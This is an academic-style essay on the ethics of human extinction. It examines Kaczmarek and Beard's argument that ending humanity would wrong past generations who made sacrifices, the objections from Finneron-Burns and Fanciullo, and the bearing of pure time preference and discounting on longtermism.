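Finneron-Burns's *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* appeared online in November 2021 and in print in *Utilitas* in 2022. She argues that the idea of realising the benefits of a sacrifice is ambiguous, and that the argument against extinction relies on an unsupported assumption about existential benefits. In *Why prevent human extinction?* (2024), Fanciullo calls her critique "convincing".

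Kaczmarek and Beard's reply, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, is an undated manuscript. They probably wrote it around 2022, since its reference list includes a book chapter from that year but gives only the online details of Finneron-Burns's article. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, since *Crossref Citations*, which lists works that cite the original paper, has entries up to 2024 but none for the reply. Western University's *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns* page lists, among her current research questions, whether we have an obligation to our ancestors to preserve the species.

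**Does trust need an agreement?** Kaczmarek and Beard had suggested that people who make a sacrifice for someone entrust that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible. By their account, Finneron-Burns objects that trust requires a prior agreement, which we cannot have with our forebears. She imagines giving her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. In her view, they have not betrayed her trust.

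Kaczmarek and Beard think that the neighbours betray her trust, but with adequate justification. To trust people, in their sense, is to expect them to do what they ought to do, which needs no agreement. The neighbours' fault is that they disregarded the reasons her sacrifice gave them, not that they went against her wishes. But going without the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own, perhaps more than she can ask. Kaczmarek and Beard allow them an "agent-centred prerogative", permission to give their own lives some extra weight.

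Beard and Kaczmarek admit that "trust" may be the wrong word for this attitude. If they drop the word, Finneron-Burns's point about agreements becomes much weaker, since few people think Jeff needed to sign anything before he could wrong Michael. But Liver Transplant is then the only support for the claim that sacrifices create reasons, and many people who share the intuition about Jeff will not think the neighbours did anything wrong, even pro tanto. One difference is that Michael gave up ten years of his life, while someone with a million dollars to spare may not have sacrificed much.

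The prerogative is also a problem for Kaczmarek and Beard. If wanting a dream kitchen can justify the neighbours in ignoring the college fund, wanting nine more centuries of life should be able to justify a great deal. The long-lived people would be ignoring a much more important reason than the neighbours, since all of humanity's future is at stake, but they would also have much more to lose.

Finneron-Burns takes Kaczmarek and Beard to mean that a sacrifice is not morally worthwhile unless the beneficiary realises its full benefits. She objects that this standard seems far too demanding, since hardly anyone gets everything possible out of what others have done for them. If a sacrifice can be worthwhile without its full benefits being realised, she adds, our ancestors' sacrifices may have become worthwhile long ago.

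Kaczmarek and Beard reply that they never meant to draw a line. A sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, and it is always better to make it more so, however much good it has already done. Whether the living have an obligation depends on at least three things:

- how worthwhile the sacrifice would be with and without their help
- how much helping would cost them
- how well the obligation would fit with burdens they are already disposed to bear

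The second of these involves what the philosopher F. M. Kamm calls the "efforts standard", which is how great a burden a duty can justify imposing on the person who has it. Kamm distinguishes this from which duty takes precedence when two conflict.

This is a good answer to the demand for a cut-off. Tallness also comes in degrees, and we can decide who needs a longer bed without saying exactly where tallness begins. Still, Finneron-Burns's reading was understandable. In a sentence of the original paper that Fanciullo quotes, Kaczmarek and Beard say that "only if future generations actually exist" and have lives worth living "will these sacrifices be worthwhile", which sounds like a condition that a sacrifice either meets or fails.

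The idea of degrees, on which more is always better, also implies that the dead have some complaint whenever we get less than we could from what they gave us, which is nearly all the time. Extinction would then be an extreme case of something we do every day. And past sacrifices have already done a lot of good. Michael gave up ten years of his life and Jeff got four months from it, but the people who helped to eradicate smallpox have saved a huge number of lives, and would have done so even if humanity ended tomorrow. To know how strong their complaint would be, we would need to know how much more worthwhile their efforts become as further generations benefit, and the reply gives no way to measure this.

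While answering Finneron-Burns, Kaczmarek and Beard came to think that the Unfinished Business Account may be too weak, because it requires the benefactor to expect a greater good than the one given up. Suppose Michael gives up ten years of life for a transplant that can give Jeff at most eight, and, as before, Jeff drinks himself to death in four months. The account doesn't apply, although Jeff seems to wrong Michael here too. People may give up more than others gain, and doing so is often admirable by common-sense standards.

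They suggest a "quick-fix", replacing "a greater" good with "some" good, but warn that there may be other complications. One is that the fix revives the cathedral builder's complaint. The original wording let the living reply that the cathedral was never going to be worth what he gave up for it, but now any good is enough to give him a complaint, and only the limits on burden and fit protect his descendants.

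**Does the argument assume what it needs to prove?** Finneron-Burns's other main criticism starts from the fact that in Liver Transplant the benefit goes to a person. If extinction is analogous, avoiding it must also benefit someone or something. According to Kaczmarek and Beard, she considers whether it could benefit humanity itself or the people who would come to exist.

If humanity is the beneficiary, she takes the benefit to be a longer lifespan for the species. But then one human being who lived for two billion years would do more for humanity than six billion people living together over the next five thousand years, which seems wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard agree, but they think this shows only that humanity's good involves more than its lifespan. Frick's account of humanity's final value, which includes history, culture and family ties, is one way to explain what else matters.

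Beard and Kaczmarek prefer the other candidate, and here Finneron-Burns accuses them of begging the question. They assume that causing people to exist with good lives benefits those people, and she doesn't think their intended readers have to accept that.

Kaczmarek and Beard admit making the assumption but say it is weaker than she supposes. Someone who holds the No Complainants Claim can believe that existing is good for people while denying that this gives anyone a moral reason to create them. Their original argument doesn't rely on such a reason. It holds that only the dead have a complaint, and that future people's lives count only because they affect how worthwhile past sacrifices turn out to be. Only readers who deny that existing can be good for people would reject the assumption, and Kaczmarek and Beard expect there to be few of them.

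This reply mostly answers the charge of begging the question. It may do little to persuade Finneron-Burns, who has argued that existence is a condition for having interests, not an interest itself.

It is also unclear how the sacrifice creates a moral claim. Kaczmarek and Beard think that the prospect of wonderful future lives can give people non-moral reasons to make sacrifices, and that once they have made them, letting that future vanish would wrong them. Promising to come to your party can likewise give me a duty I didn't have before, but I impose that duty on myself. In Kaczmarek and Beard's account, the person who makes the sacrifice binds others, who agreed to nothing and may not have been born yet, to pursue a good that they previously had no moral reason to pursue. Liver Transplant cannot show that a sacrifice can do this, because Jeff's life already matters morally, whether or not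 Michael gives up anything to save it.

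## How strong is the reason to preserve humanity, and does it support longtermism?

Beard and Kaczmarek's two arguments each provide a pro tanto reason not to end humanity, but neither establishes how strong that reason is. In their paper on people who are never born, they insist that someone can accept that future lives have value without taking any view on how to weigh that value against other things. Their reply to Finneron-Burns lists what the strength of a debt to the dead depends on, but offers no way to measure it. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, even people who are confident that survival is good may need to know how good it is before deciding how much priority to give to extinction risk.

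Longtermists usually measure the strength of the reason to preserve humanity by multiplying the number of possible future lives by the change in the probability that those lives exist. Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, and that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives. On average the project adds a million lives, so it looks better than saving a hundred thousand people today. Scanlon's Individualist Restriction rules out adding different people's claims together in this way. Each possible person gains only a one-in-a-million chance of living, so someone alive today who will certainly die without help has a much stronger claim, even if we give existing people no priority. Some contractualists would judge claims by how people actually fare rather than by their chances. This would make each possible person's claim stronger, but they still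 wouldn't add the claims together.

The argument from past sacrifices makes the number of future people relevant again, though less directly. A dead soldier's complaint depends on how worthwhile his sacrifice turns out to be, which presumably depends on how many people benefit from it. The strength of his single complaint could therefore reflect a trillion future lives. But Kaczmarek and Beard also hold that the dead cannot oblige anyone to give up more than they themselves gave up. On their view, the soldier can't demand the enormous sacrifices that longtermist calculations sometimes seem to require, however much good is at stake.

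### Fanciullo's dilemma

Fanciullo doubts that anyone can give reasons like these a sensible weight. He contrasts two kinds of view about why humanity's survival would be good. On the "welfare aggregation view", the value of humanity's future is just the sum of the good and bad in future lives. "Additional value views" hold that something else counts too. His examples are Frick's appeal to humanity's final value, Samuel Scheffler's claim that we have reason to extend the chain of human generations, and Kaczmarek and Beard's appeal to past sacrifices. Fanciullo thinks these views are intuitively more attractive but run into trouble when future lives are not worth living.

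In his version of extinction, everyone alive lives out their life and nobody is born after them. He compares this with three futures in which humanity continues indefinitely:

- Every life is miserable.
- Every life is barely not worth living.
- Every life is barely worth living.

Extinction seems clearly better than the future of misery. Fanciullo expects defenders of additional values to say that it is also better than a future of lives just short of worth living, but worse than a future of lives barely worth living. Suppose we start with the future in which every life is barely worth living and make one life at a time slightly worse, until none is worth living. Fanciullo asks at what point survival stops being better than extinction.

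As an invented example, suppose there will be 1,000 people, each with a life worth either plus one or minus one. If only welfare counts, survival and extinction are equally good when there are 500 lives of each kind. With 499 good lives and 501 bad ones, the total is minus two. Fanciullo argues that if survival is no better than extinction in that case, the additional value is worth hardly more than the difference made by one life, so it is unclear why anyone should bother with it. If survival is still better, the additional value must be offset at some lower total. A value of 300, for example, would be offset at 350 good lives and 650 bad ones. But he sees no principled reason to choose 300 over 200 or 400.

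A defender might say that survival and extinction are "imprecisely equal" over some range. Fanciullo borrows this idea from Parfit, whose example was Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein would not have put him ahead. Imprecise equality allows some vagueness in the middle, but survival still has to become worse than extinction at some point. That point might come only when the last good life disappears, but Fanciullo finds this hard to believe, because one barely good life among indefinitely many bad ones should not make so much difference.

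He doesn't claim to have refuted additional value views. There may be a correct weight that we can't discover. But he thinks we should be suspicious of these views, especially since the welfare aggregation view always gives a straightforward answer.

I think Fanciullo asks for too much precision. Few people could say how many hours of pain it would be worth enduring to save a great painting, but they don't conclude that the painting has almost no value. The welfare aggregation view also seems more precise than it is, because he stipulates how good each life is. With real lives, somebody has to decide how much a happy childhood counts against a painful old age and when a life stops being worth living, and those judgements can look just as arbitrary.

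The charge of weightlessness has a different problem. Suppose survival has an additional value of 300, but only if total welfare is not negative. With 500 good lives and 500 bad ones, survival is better than extinction by 300, and with one fewer good life it is worse by two. That drop is strange, but it doesn't make the additional value tiny. Such a value would rarely change whether survival is better than extinction, but it could greatly affect how much better it is, and so how much people should do to prevent extinction.

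Fanciullo has since reached a similar conclusion. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he separates "outright" additional values from "conditional" ones and concludes that many conditional views avoid the attack entirely. He adds that different conditional views have their own drawbacks and that all of them face a further challenge. The paper's abstract does not name Kaczmarek and Beard, but in a 2024 footnote Fanciullo suggested that theirs may be a conditional view, since they say that past sacrifices will be worthwhile only if future people "enjoy lives that are worth living". If he was right, his later paper makes their position easier to defend.

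Kaczmarek and Beard may not hold an additional value view at all. They claim that ending humanity would wrong the dead, and an act can wrong someone even if it makes things go better. If I break a promise to you to help a stranger slightly more than I would have helped you, the outcome may be better, but you still have grounds to complain. Fanciullo acknowledges that they write about worthwhileness rather than value, but he treats the two as similar enough for his purposes.

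The difference helps Kaczmarek and Beard with the future in which no life is worth living. If later people would have no good to enjoy, the living do not fail to promote it by letting humanity end, so the dead seem to have no complaint. Mixed futures are harder because some people would have good lives, which gives the dead a complaint if humanity ends, while others would have bad lives and could complain about being created. We still have to weigh these complaints, and Fanciullo can ask when one side outweighs the other. But we constantly weigh duties against each other without knowing exactly how much each one counts. My promise to come to your wedding has real weight, for example, even though nobody knows precisely how ill I have to feel before I may miss it.

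His argument has less to do with the claims of people who are never born. Those claims concern the good that future people would find in their own lives, which is what the welfare aggregation view counts. Beard and Kaczmarek disagree with that view about why this good matters, and perhaps about whether to add it up, but they don't need any value beyond this good.

### Why care less about later well-being?

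In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, their paper in *The Monist*, Beard and Kaczmarek move further from standard longtermism. They defend a pure time preference, which means giving future well-being less weight than present well-being, apart from any adjustment for people growing richer. Economists write the rate at which to discount future consumption as

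r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is the pure time preference. If g is 2%, η is 1.5 and δ is 1%, then r is 4% a year. The formula comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that a positive δ was "ethically indefensible". Many moral philosophers agree with him.

Beard and Kaczmarek think so too if the idea is that well-being is worth less because of its date. But a parent can have good reason to care more about her own child without believing that her child's well-being is worth more than a stranger's. They think our position in time gives us similar reasons, and they discuss four.

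One consideration is equality, since later people will probably be richer and it seems unfair to ask poorer people to sacrifice for them. Economists usually build this concern into η. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor objected that if η were 3, a transfer from a rich person to someone with a fifth as much would be worthwhile even if 99% of the money were lost on the way, because the poorer person would value each extra pound 125 times as much. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that η should be measured rather than set by moral views, so concern for equality belongs in δ, the rate of pure time preference. This stretches the idea of a "pure" time preference, since it brings back an adjustment for growing richer, but they regard the disagreement about purity as mostly terminological.

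People also have special duties to those close to them, and these relationships weaken over generations. Future people may also never exist, and Stern set δ at 0.1% a year solely to allow for the risk of extinction. Beard and Kaczmarek add that benefits to people who already exist may matter more than creating new people. They cite a case by Partha Dasgupta in which we can either give a dying person fifty more happy years or let them die and create someone else who will have fifty happy years. Many people think we have more reason to save the existing person.

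The last reason comes from Harry Lloyd, who imagines that Betty is trapped in a bunker and can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Lloyd thinks Betty has a special duty to the first group because the parts of the world that she and they can affect overlap more. Beard and Kaczmarek don't accept that sharing responsibilities creates such a duty. A man whose ex-wife and daughter are trapped in a fire shares more responsibilities with his ex-wife, including the care of their children, but he should obviously rescue his daughter.

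Beard and Kaczmarek take a simpler point from Lloyd's case, that people can affect the future but not the past. This means that only people alive now can help those who need help now, while later people can get help from us and from their own contemporaries. To isolate this feature, they describe some mining accidents.

Beard and Kaczmarek consider a case in which miners are trapped in two shafts, A and B, and rescuers can pass through a narrow tunnel from A to B but not back. You are a rescuer in A and can help one person. Miners in B can get help from rescuers in either shaft, so if every rescuer treated all the miners alike, those in B would receive more care. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should give priority to miners in A. In their view, counting everyone equally means that each person receives an equal amount of care, not that each of us must care equally about everyone.

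In another accident, two miners in one shaft can save a third, while 200 miners in another shaft can save 100. If you refuse to help in the smaller group, the whole burden falls on one other person. In the larger group, 199 potential rescuers remain, and 99 of them could also refuse without anyone dying. The duty to help seems stronger in the smaller group, and people in the present are in a similar position, because fewer people can help their contemporaries.

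Finally, a miner climbing out of a collapsed shaft passes many others who need help. She can rescue them more easily than people on the surface can, but it seems unfair to leave all the rescuing to her. Likewise, present people can make investments that benefit the future for a very long time, so it is often easier for us to help later generations than for them to help themselves. The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed that if δ is zero, even a tiny benefit to each of infinitely many generations can justify a further sacrifice by the first. He called this demand an "unacceptable strain".

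Beard and Kaczmarek suggest using the long-term interest rate to judge when such sacrifices are fair. At a rate of 3%, a sacrifice of one unit now would have to produce more than about 19 units in a hundred years, or about seven trillion in a thousand years. This is a demanding test for benefits in the far future.

The mine cases make it plausible that people should sometimes favour their contemporaries, but they don't support any particular yearly rate, and Beard and Kaczmarek don't propose one. The priority for shaft A also seems to depend on whether the rescuers in shaft B will do their part. It is unclear why we should still care less about future people if we know they won't help each other. Beard and Kaczmarek recognise this as an important challenge and leave it for later work.

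### Does discounting leave the case for survival intact?

Beard and Kaczmarek think that discounting future well-being has a "relatively small and unimportant" effect on the case for preventing extinction. They think it mainly weakens arguments for maximising the amount of well-being in the future.

Their main example is Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument. A technologically mature civilisation spread among the stars could contain vastly more well-being than ours, so every year of delay in creating it loses a huge amount. Beard and Kaczmarek take Bostrom to argue that creating it sooner would be worth almost any sacrifice by people alive now. But his 2003 paper concluded that utilitarians should care much more about reaching that future safely than quickly, because a delay would lose only a small fraction of the well-being that extinction would.

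A simple calculation shows when discounting has the effect Beard and Kaczmarek describe. Suppose humanity will last a million years with the same well-being every year, unless it goes extinct now. The table gives each benefit in years' worth of present well-being.

| Benefit | No discounting | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Well-being is 0.01% higher every year | 100 | 0.01 |
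| Well-being doubles after 1,000 years | 999,000 | 0.005 |

Discounting makes survival 10,000 times less valuable here. It shrinks a uniform gain of 0.01% by the same factor, so survival remains 10,000 times as important as that gain. Only the doubling of well-being in the distant future loses much more value. Without discounting, that doubling is worth almost as much as survival, but at a 1% discount rate survival is worth about 20,000 times as much. So discounting makes survival relatively more important only when the competing benefits arrive later.

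Speeding up progress may not be a benefit of that kind. Suppose well-being will rise tenfold in a hundred years, and we can make this happen one year sooner. Without discounting, survival is worth about 1.1 million times as much as the extra year of high well-being. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it is worth only about 130 times as much, because the extra year comes fairly soon and most of the benefits of survival come much later. Discounting therefore strengthens the case for speed relative to the case for safety, the opposite of what Beard and Kaczmarek want. Their claim does hold if the improvement is 2,000 years away, because discounting then removes almost all the benefit of speeding it up.

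The remaining case for survival is still substantial. At a 1% annual discount rate, lowering the risk of immediate extinction by one in a thousand is worth about five weeks of the whole world's well-being, which would justify a great deal of effort. But 63% of the discounted value of survival comes from the next hundred years, and 99% from the next 460 or so. People who live hundreds of thousands of years from now barely count. Most people could therefore accept this reason to prevent extinction without being longtermists.

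Beard and Kaczmarek may find a better defence in the mine cases than in a uniform discount rate. They say we should care less about later people because others will be able to help them. But nobody born later can prevent an extinction that happens this century, so the future is like a shaft whose miners only we can reach. Beard and Kaczmarek make a similar point about lesser disasters, arguing that we should prioritise an early catastrophe that only we can prevent over a worse one that later generations will have some chance to prevent. On this reasoning, we could leave many improvements to our descendants and still have a strong duty to prevent extinction.

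### How other philosophers have responded

The argument from past sacrifices has received modest attention. In May 2026, *Crossref Citations* listed twelve entries for works citing the *Utilitas* paper, one of them by Beard and Kaczmarek. Seven of the entries are for works by Finneron-Burns, Knutzen or Fanciullo, including a handbook chapter by Knutzen that is listed twice.

Knutzen mentions the paper as an attempt to explain why extinction would be bad without assuming that adding happy people makes the world better. He is "quite skeptical" of appealing to debts to the past and sets them aside. But he finds it plausible that creating a happy person benefits that person and that this may be at least a weak reason to create them, so he is closer to Beard and Kaczmarek's other argument. *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, a discussion note, has since criticized his own proposal about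 unfinished cultural projects.

Owen Clifton's 2025 paper in *The Philosophical Quarterly* is about a different view, that extinction matters because it would end rational activity. According to the abstract published by Queen's University, he argues that we have reason "to make people rational, not to make rational people", which echoes Narveson's quip about happy people. He does not discuss past sacrifices in the abstract. A similar objection would not obviously work against Kaczmarek and Beard, who want to make past sacrifices more worthwhile, not to bring about more sacrifices.

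In *Injustice without Victims or Arguments from Generational Overlap?* (2025), Anca Gheaus and Tim Meijers look for duties of justice between generations that do not rely heavily on impersonal values. They favour arguments based on the overlap between generations. Their abstract does not mention debts to the dead, but their approach would avoid one of Kaczmarek and Beard's difficulties, explaining how we can owe duties to people who died before we were born.
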